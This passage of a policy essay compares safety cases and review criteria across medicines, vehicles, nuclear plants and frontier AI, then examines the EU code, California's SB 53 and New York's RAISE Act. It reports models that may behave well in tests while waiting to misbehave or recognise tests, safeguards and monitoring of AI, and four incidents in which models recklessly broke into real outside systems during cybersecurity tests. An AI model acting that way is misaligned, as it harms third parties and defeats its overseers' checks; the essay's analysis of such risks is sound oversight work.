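This argument is strong if the regulator knows the vehicles are safer, but early in deployment it does not. A first fleet is also small, so a short delay causes few deaths directly, although it may slow later improvements. The statistical objection weakens as fleets drive further, and Waymo, the largest US operator, passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. The objections about fairness and negligence do not weaken with mileage, but they depend more on how the public will react, and Koopman and Widen offer little evidence about that. One study they cite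 found that people might tolerate vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers and would broadly accept a hundredfold improvement. This finding supports a stricter overall figure more directly than it supports the other five criteria.

### Nuclear regulators ask about consequence and autonomy

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out broad, non-binding principles for developers and plant operators. The regulators say the care needed depends mainly on what would happen if the AI failed and how much it does without human involvement. A model that sorts maintenance reports for an engineer would need far less scrutiny than one that adjusts a reactor's controls.

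These two factors resemble FDA's decision consequence and model influence, but autonomy and influence can differ. A model that advises an operator who has no other source of information about a fault has low autonomy, because the operator takes the action, but high influence. A regulator who assessed only autonomy might rely too much on the operator as a safeguard.

The nuclear industry had no agreed AI standards of its own, so the three regulators advised starting from existing safety and security engineering. They also discussed human factors, the design of the surrounding system, life cycle management and safety cases. The surrounding system is especially important because engineers still cannot reliably estimate failure rates even for ordinary digital controls. If a simple, separate device keeps a valve within safe limits whatever the AI commands, the safety case can rest mainly on that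 device. Otherwise the operator has to justify relying on the model, and could claim almost no credit for it under Britain's starting limit for computer-based systems.

A month later, a Southwest Research Institute study for the NRC identified gaps in the agency's guidance. Some guides, for instance, assume that a trained operator will carry out an action, so they have no criteria for an AI system that might take it over.

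### When the model changes

The table compares the three sectors. The nuclear column combines the joint paper with the existing rules for digital systems.

| | Medicines | Vehicles | Nuclear plants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does adequacy depend on a stated use? | Yes, on the context of use | Yes, on the driving conditions that the manufacturer defines | Yes, on the function, the consequences of failure and the AI's autonomy |
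| Who decides? | The sponsor makes the first judgement, and FDA can disagree | An authority before sale in Europe; in the United States the manufacturer, with recalls if a defect appears | The regulator, before the plant makes an important safety change |
| What happens after an update? | The company repeats the affected tests and reports changes that affect performance | The manufacturer manages updates and monitors vehicles on the road | The plant would probably have to repeat its checks on the new version |

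Model updates cause the least trouble in a drug trial, where FDA usually assesses what a model produced at one point in time. In a factory, the model keeps running while materials and equipment change, and it may also adapt by itself. FDA therefore expects manufacturers to monitor performance, decide in advance what would trigger a new test, and retrain and retest the model if necessary. A manufacturer can also propose in its application which later changes it may make without asking FDA first.

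Nuclear rules leave less room for this. Britain's independent checks apply to the version the plant will install, so evidence about one version would not automatically cover a retrained one. This is manageable if the plant keeps the model unchanged for years, but would be a serious obstacle for a model that learns during operation.

Vehicle manufacturers send updates over the air to fix faults and sometimes to add features, and Koopman and Widen found that regulators were still struggling to fit these updates into their rules. An older UN rule, Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to have an audited process for updates and go back to the approval authority if an update affects what it approved. The new rules add monitoring and reporting throughout the vehicle's life, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

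Monitoring can catch common problems quickly, but it takes much longer to detect a change in the rate of deaths. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month would need about 22 months to drive 222 million miles without a death. If the manufacturer updates the software monthly, those miles cover about 22 versions, and the manufacturer has to explain in the safety case why evidence from earlier versions still applies to the current one.

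## 2024 to 2026: Safety arguments for the most capable AI models

The FDA and the vehicle regulators start from a stated use, but the developer of a frontier AI model can't define a narrow one, because millions of people may use the same model to write software, plan a holiday or ask about chemistry. The developer can still state who gets access and which safeguards apply, and Buhl and colleagues treat those conditions as the setting that the safety case covers.

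Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) had published one of the first detailed proposals, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, seven months earlier, in March 2024. They thought that existing demands for evidence were too vague. For instance, a California bill of the time asked developers to determine that a model had no hazardous capabilities but did not explain what would show this.

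Their procedure borrows from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The developer describes the models, the software and staff around them, and the decision at issue. It then lists specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's servers. It must also justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who adapt the model will keep to the terms of service. Next, it divides the whole into smaller systems and works out what each could do alone. Finally, it works out what they could do together, which an FMEA usually doesn't cover.

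### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make into four groups.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What a reviewer would have to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Whether failing the test tasks really means the model can't do the harm |
| Control | The model could not cause one while certain safeguards are in place | Whether the testers tried good enough strategies against those safeguards |
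| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended | Whether good behaviour in tests will continue in use |
| Deference | AI advisers judge the model to be safe | Whether the advisers are honest and at least as reliable as human experts |

To make an inability argument, testers first list ways that users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. They then design stand-in tasks that any model able to carry out those plans could also do, train the model on these tasks, and show that it still fails. The list is the weak point because testers have limited time, while users can keep trying new methods for as long as the model is available.

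The argument also stops working once the model passes the tests. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down the table as models improved, and in one area this has begun. By August 2026, the AI company Anthropic's best task-based tests of its models' research ability were saturated, according to a summary of the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The models did so well that the tests could no longer show how close they were to a dangerous level.

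A trustworthiness argument has to account for rare inputs that make a model misbehave badly. If a model does something dangerous on one request in 10 million, a developer who tests it on a million requests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users send 100 million requests a day, the model will misbehave about ten times a day. A model might also behave well in tests because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, and Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances.

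"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates sixteen example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None gets full marks on all three.

### How safe is safe enough

Buhl and colleagues described in more detail what a finished safety case should contain. Its objective must be an outcome, so "we used the best available tests" doesn't qualify. Several AI companies had already published safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Under this requirement, a developer can't make a safety case just by showing that a model complies with the framework. It must also explain why a compliant model is safe enough, including why the framework's thresholds are where they are.

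In their worked sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Clymer and colleagues used the example of a 0.1 percent limit on the chance of a catastrophe that might kill thousands during the period the approval covers. Both limits are only illustrations, but if that period is a year, they differ by a factor of 10,000, which shows how much two careful teams can disagree about what is safe enough.

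Nobody could confirm either limit from experience. The rule for software tests requires about 3/*p* trials without a failure, so confirming the stricter limit would take 30 million years of failure-free operation, and the looser one 3,000 years. The reviewer therefore has to judge the reasoning, because a first year without a failure adds almost no evidence.

Other parts of the sketch are much easier to check. The case includes a margin for a year of improvements in the prompts and software around the model, and for further training using up to about a tenth of the original computing power. Once the developer exceeds the margin, it must write a new case. For example, if each later round of training uses 4 percent of the original computing power, the third round brings the total to 12 percent and the old case no longer applies. A reviewer could verify the total from the company's training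 records.

### An opposing case and the end of approval

Clymer and colleagues also recommended that regulators review the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which a team independent of the developer would argue that the AI system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave had used the same term after the Nimrod crash, but as a better name for the safety case itself.

The second document directly addresses the objection that people who write a case for safety stop looking for danger. It would help most with omissions, since the opposing team succeeds by finding what the developer left out. But the team needs nearly the same access as the developer, because outsiders who know only what the company has published will probably miss a fault in the tests behind the argument, though they can criticise the written argument itself.

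METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is fairly close to this idea. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents, meaning agents that pursue aims their developer did not intend, working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies took part, and METR reported that they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. However, METR was estimating the risk and was not assigned to argue one side.

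Clymer and colleagues also wanted approval to expire after a fixed period, as certificates do in other industries. Until then, auditors would keep checking whether the case still held and revoke certification if new evidence invalidated it. A well-structured case makes revocation easier because it states its premises in advance. If the developer argued that a model can't do a certain task and a customer gets it to do that task, a premise has failed and the auditor can act without waiting for an accident. Revocation is much less useful if the company has already published the model's weights, because it can't recall the copies.

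For judging the cases, Clymer and colleagues proposed soft guidelines, with hard standards where appropriate. They considered hard standards more objective.

### The objection from safety engineers

Some safety engineers think this work uses the term "safety case" without following the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue this at length in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. All three work at the University of York, and Habli co-wrote the 2020 review that found little evidence on whether safety cases work.

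Their main complaint is that most of the frontier AI papers concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas engineers in established practice start the case when development starts and update it until they retire the system. With a finished model, the developer argues that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong, while an aircraft maker argues that its design choices reduced the danger and uses tests as one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision the company has already made.

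They also found technical faults. For example, one published template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough. They object to hard standards because a safety case is supposed to adapt to the system. They also point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the original proposal was to replace safety cases with risk cases rather than to add a second document.

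The critique's complaint about timing matters because a reviewer can learn little from tests of a finished model about whether the company considered safer training methods. Clymer and colleagues said that their method could extend to decisions about training, and Buhl and colleagues noted that some industries begin the case before development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both points but consider the treatment too thin. The objection to hard standards is weaker, since Britain's nuclear regulator combines flexible cases with fixed limits on the reliability a plant may claim for software. The military's decision is also weak evidence about whether an independent team should write an opposing document, because that proposal is different from a change of name.

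Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers who adopt safety cases because other industries use them lose that reason if they don't also use those industries' established techniques. The argument is logical, but the evidence in those industries is so weak that following their methods more closely would not prove that an AI safety case works.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection. He thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

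### The argument in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the 186-page August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. The report covers February to July. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is structured like a safety case, with eight main claims, several of which have supporting claims. One supporting claim is about the training processes for the models in the report, so Anthropic was already using some of the development evidence that the York critics wanted.

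The third main claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is "very unlikely". The four supporting claims are that it is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process, and direct tests of alignment. Several moderate reasons can together make a strong case only if they don't share a weakness.

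Suppose two kinds of evidence would each miss a badly misaligned model 20 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. But if half of each one's misses happen because the model recognises that it is being tested, both will miss it about 11 percent of the time. Assuming independence here is the same error as treating two channels that share a program as independent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, so a reviewer should ask which of the four reasons would still hold if they do.

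The seventh claim is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. A reviewer could disprove it by naming a plausible threat that the company missed, but could hardly confirm it. The nuclear guideline that asks for a "comprehensive" search for failure modes has the same problem. The section also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. This resembles a deference argument, which requires a trustworthy adviser, but the section is meant to establish whether Claude is trustworthy.

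In October, METR's staff published a fairly light review of this section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions.

### METR's review of the claims about AI research

METR examined the section on automated research in much more depth. That section addresses the danger that AI could speed up its own development so much that risky capabilities appear suddenly.

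METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents since 2025, starting with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assessed a later document under headings that included adequacy of information and analytical rigour. When METR reviewed the February 2026 edition of the risk report, it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research but did not think the evidence adequately supported it. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the argument also missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

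METR investigated that possibility next, studying from 12 August to 29 October how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It saw the private version of the August report, test scores for unreleased models, measurements of training methods and computing, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) describes this work and quotes METR's text at length. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's records rather than running its own tests.

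METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The investigation produced two documents, both published on 5 November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

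The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how much harder the score's creators assume some tasks are than others. If the hardest tasks count as much harder than the rest, the same set of solved tasks looks like faster progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumption about task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Unusually slow progress before late 2025 could also make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

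METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026. On that estimate, if the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI's help alone would have raised it only to 1.8. A threshold based on all acceleration could therefore produce a different result from one based only on AI's share.

In informal polls, staff reported much larger effects on their own work, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and many of the experiments may lead nowhere.

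### Why METR called the report an understatement

The public version of the August report said that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

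The public statement was probably true, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to the threshold of 2. If the estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 46 percent, before allowing for Anthropic's view that the estimate was too high. Few readers would guess that from "not yet by a factor of 2". A reviewer could require reports to give the estimate and its range whenever the estimate is near a threshold.

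In its other document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

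### What readers could not check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic was entitled to redact it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding that it saw no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, so readers can't examine that analysis as they can the benchmark trend and its uncertainties. METR's warning that progress could accelerate further depends partly on this finding. METR said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can't tell whether another expert with the same data would disagree.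 METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. The safety reason is plausible, but both reasons support the same redactions, so a reader can't tell which one justified a particular cut.

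METR's two reviews of the August report suggest that deeper access can make a review harder for the public to check. The October reviewers saw only the report and could publish everything they wrote, while the November team saw far more but couldn't publish much of its evidence. A government reviewer with a duty of confidentiality could still base its decision on evidence the public can't see. METR can't refuse approval or require another test, so its influence depends on whether readers believe it.

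### A criterion from tests that reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Anthropic described the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

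Sandboxing means running a model in an environment cut off from other systems. Anthropic's August report lists sandboxing during training and evaluations among the measures that block harmful actions, so a reviewer had good reason to ask for evidence that it worked.

A reviewer could derive a criterion by following the steps that NRC applied to the Fort Calhoun fire. The immediate cause of the harm was an unintended outside connection in the test environment, and ensuring that nothing in that environment could reach an outside system would have prevented it. The reviewer could therefore require that, before each test, someone who did not build the environment try to reach outside systems from within it and record that every attempt failed.

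This check would probably have caught the fault if someone had run it on the environment the models actually used. A review of the design documents might have missed it, because a correct design doesn't reveal setup errors.

The check has to cover every test environment, because a sample can easily miss a fault. If two of a company's 200 environments have an unintended connection, an auditor who tries ten at random has only about a 10 percent chance of finding a faulty one. Checking them all means automating most of the work, and the company has to repeat the check after any change. An automated check can still miss a connection, for example if the people who wrote it made the same wrong assumption about the network as the people who built the environment.

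Some tests also need an outside connection, perhaps to a service that the model has to use, so they could not meet the criterion as written. The reviewer would have to decide whether an exception for them is narrow enough, which is the kind of judgement that the criterion was supposed to replace.

The more serious gap concerns the models' behaviour, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. According to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company had earlier told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and then walked the letter back. A regulator who accepted the misconfiguration explanation would have asked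 only for better isolation. The same models could then have passed the review and gone to customers who deliberately connect them to the internet, where isolation offers no protection.

To cover this, a second criterion could require the developer to show that the model stops and asks when a fully isolated test contains convincing signs that the targets are real. The result would be hard to interpret if the model recognised the test, because it might stop there but carry on in a real system. The four incidents are unusual evidence because the targets were real and the models had been told they were not. A reviewer should ask for records of such incidents as well as the results of planned tests, but can use those records only if the company reports the incidents.

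## 2025 to 2026: What AI laws and codes require a developer to show

METR could review Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic agreed to share it. Lawmakers have since started to make some disclosure compulsory. The main instruments are a European Union code of practice and laws in California and New York, all aimed at developers of the most capable models. The European code requires a developer to explain why a model's risks are acceptable, while the two state laws mainly require a developer to describe how it manages risk and to follow that description.

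### A written justification for Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. A chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies choose whether to sign the code and may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

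A company that signs writes a framework covering all its models and a Model Report on each one. It sends both to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Model Report must contain a "detailed justification" for treating the model's systemic risks as acceptable, including the safety margin. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This comes close to a safety case, and reviewers can use the list to monitor the justification's premises, as Clymer and colleagues had wanted.

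The evidence must include all relevant test results, how the company ran and scored the tests, and how it drew out the model's full abilities. For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

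The glossary defines several of the words that set the standard. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at the time, and "state of the art" means the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. The glossary does not define "acceptable". Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them and applies them to its own model.

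A standard based on what developers accept could be circular. If every company gave its model one attempt at each test task, one attempt would count as best practice, even if it revealed little. But the code requires model tests to be at least state of the art. If a university team showed that ten attempts reveal far more, a company could no longer defend a single attempt by pointing to its competitors. The AI Office would still have to decide when a new method had become state of the art.

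The code gives figures for a few terms. It treats 20 business days as enough time for most model tests. It also describes one kind of attacker that companies must defend against as roughly a team of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is much easier for a security reviewer to work with than "appropriate".

The AI Office does not approve a model before release. The company must send the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but may take up to 15 business days longer if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith. In that case, the company sends an interim report that contains the justification but need not include the test documentation. The Office could therefore have the company's argument without most of the evidence for about three weeks after release.

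### California's duty to describe

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. The text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

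Such a developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. It must also publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

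The legislators defined catastrophic risk fairly precisely, as the risk of certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But they set no limit on how likely such an incident may be. A developer could therefore choose a very lenient threshold, publish it, comply with it and release the model, and the state would have no grounds to object under this law.

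The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the duties cover.

Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives developers a reason to word those promises vaguely. Suppose one company promises to run 50 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts at each, before every release, and another promises to test "using appropriate methods". If both release a minor update without testing it, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that the update didn't need testing.

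A misleading statement about catastrophic risk does not break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". The law does not define that phrase, so a court would have to interpret it.

### What happened to New York's replication clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter at first. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, according to the National Law Review. It also required annual independent audits and prohibited releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

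None of these three provisions is in the final law. On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed an amendment (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) that replaced the earlier provisions with a text modelled on California's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The required "safety and security protocol" became a "frontier AI framework", the term California uses (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*).

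The amendment also moved the reasonableness requirement from the model's risk to the developer's statements about that risk, because the final law includes California's good-faith defence.

New York's wording is still slightly more demanding than California's, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects. But the law does not define "in detail", and the phrase applies only to the framework. For each model, the developer has to publish only summaries of its assessments and results, so it could describe at length how it chooses tests and then report the outcome in a sentence.

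A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting requirements. It may also write rules to implement the law, and those rules could explain what "in detail" means. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no court or official has yet had to apply the phrase.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement listing their names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. An official can check the statement in minutes, but it contains almost no information about whether a model is safe.

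| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's final RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer produces | A framework and a report on each model, both for the AI Office | A public framework, a public report on each model, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same as in California, plus the disclosure statement |
| Words that set the standard | "Appropriate", "state of the art", "acceptable" | "Describes how" it "approaches" each subject | "Describes in detail how" it "handles" each subject |
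| Does the text define them? | Yes, except "acceptable" | No | No |
| Who decides? | The developer judges the risk, and the AI Office judges compliance | The developer judges the risk, and a court judges violations if the Attorney General sues | As in California, but a state office can also write rules |
| What can follow from failure? | Demands for documents, tests by the Commission, corrective measures or a recall | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

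These laws and codes also differ on which incidents a developer must report, and so on which failures reviewers can learn from. In California and New York, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. If a model breaks into an outside company's computers and none of these occurs, the break-in falls outside both definitions. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 seem to be of this kind. The European code requires a report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, so it might cover a similar break-in.

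### Two descriptions of one test

The clause that New York dropped would have made a practical difference. Here are two invented descriptions of the same test, and a developer could claim that either gives "sufficient detail". The first is short:

> We tested the model on 50 cybersecurity tasks that outside experts designed to resemble real attacks. The model had standard tools and several attempts at each task. It completed 12 percent of the tasks, well below our threshold of 50 percent.

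The second is longer:

> We tested the 3 March version of the model, with its normal safety training, on the 50 tasks in the attached set. The model made ten attempts at each task. Each attempt ran for up to six hours on a separate computer without internet access, with the attached tools and instructions. We counted a task as complete if the attached program confirmed that at least one attempt had retrieved a hidden file. The model refused to continue in 41 of the 500 attempts, and we counted these as failures. It completed 6 tasks.

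The first description covers the tasks, tools, result and threshold, so a reviewer with a checklist could mark every item as present. But an outsider could not repeat the test, because "several attempts" could mean three or a hundred. Suppose the model has a 2 percent chance of completing any task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It would complete about 2 percent of the tasks with one attempt each, 18 percent with ten and 87 percent with a hundred. The number of attempts, which the developer left out, therefore determines whether the model crosses the 50 percent threshold.

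The second description also lets a reviewer question how the developer counted refusals. Suppose the 41 refusals included at least one on each of 20 tasks that the model never completed. If the developer had assumed that the model could do the tasks it refused, the score would have been 26 of 50, or 52 percent, which is above the threshold. Anyone with the records could recalculate the score under that assumption.

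The short description would probably be enough for the model report in California or New York, since both laws require only summaries. It would fall well short of the European code, which requires the developer to explain how it scored the test and drew out the model's abilities. The longer description comes much closer to meeting the code, but the AI Office could still object to a test that left the model's refusals in place, because a determined attacker might find a way around them.

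The code's requirement for five random samples is a useful but weak check. Five samples from the 500 attempts would include a refusal only about 35 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but the drafters did not define that phrase. The number could be based on the purpose of the samples. For example, a reviewer needs about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one attempt in 100.

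A test can be repeatable and still be a poor guide to danger. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a critique of the original act by the law firm Burgher Gray, warned that controlled tests can't reproduce what happens when millions of people use a model. The firm thought developers might keep careful records of tests with little predictive value, which it called "compliance theater". This is a good reason not to treat a replicated result as proof of safety, but the records are still useful because a reviewer can't confirm the reported result without them. The European code requires tests to be reproducible and also to give a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test.

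Replication also requires access to the model and the tasks. If a developer publishes its tasks, later models may learn the answers in training, which would make the test useless. The developer can avoid this by giving the full records only to a regulator or a trusted evaluator. The European drafters listed a secure release to the AI Office as one way to show that a test is reproducible.

### European enforcement since August

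The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures. Hungary has proposed also placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

The Commission does not appear to have published any decision rejecting a company's justification yet. The AI Office may be settling disagreements privately, since it receives Model Reports in confidence and companies have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If so, other developers can't learn from those settlements what "acceptable" requires.

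Martino Lena mainly objects that the Office is enforcing definitions that the companies largely control. Under the code, a company must justify its criteria for acceptable risk, but it has wide discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Many of the company's other choices look technical even when they are judgements about which mistakes would be worse.

In one of her examples, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. This was the opposite of the choice in the invented test, and OpenAI made it because it would rather overestimate the model's abilities than miss a dangerous one. It disclosed the choice but did not identify it in the report as a value judgement. In another example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and relied on its alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurement alone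 could not settle whether this decision was acceptable.

She proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Each company would record its choice at each point and the principle behind it. The Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could compare companies and question the outliers. This would work well for refusals, because a reviewer could see at once which companies count them as successes and which as failures. The list would be less useful for choices nobody had recognised as such, and companies could answer with standard phrases. The Office would still need its power to run tests to check whether the answers were true.

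### An American review with unpublished criteria

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Companies would give the government access for up to 30 days. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor.

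Taking part is voluntary, and an executive order can't create a new licensing system by itself, but refusing could still hurt a developer. In about eight weeks after the executive order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). About 100 organisations had early access under the process, and the government had not published how it chose them.

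A columnist at Semafor partly defended the secrecy, arguing that the review is useful mainly because it gives the government an early look at new abilities for cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private. The columnist also thought there was little to hide so far, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. Secrecy also stops developers from training their models to pass the test tasks. But the columnist acknowledged that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate models.

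De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should review models and classify some of its methods, but she wants it to publish the rules around the tests. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades. The government published the key lengths that triggered its rules, so companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keep the test tasks secret.

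She also argues that every review should end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, from release to restriction under a named legal power, with written reasons and a route of appeal. Developers need the reasons to challenge a decision, and publishing them would make it easier for the government to show that a restriction was not a political favour to a competitor.

De Mooy's proposal on deadlines is harder to accept as it stands. If the review period ends without a decision, she would let the developer release the model unless the government invokes a legal power to stop it. That protects companies from endless delay, but a company could also use up the period by sending its evidence late. Late information from the applicant was one reason the nuclear review at Limerick overran. The government could guard against this by starting the period only after checking that a submission is complete, as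 the NRC does with its acceptance reviews. De Mooy points out that the current 30-day period has no defined start.

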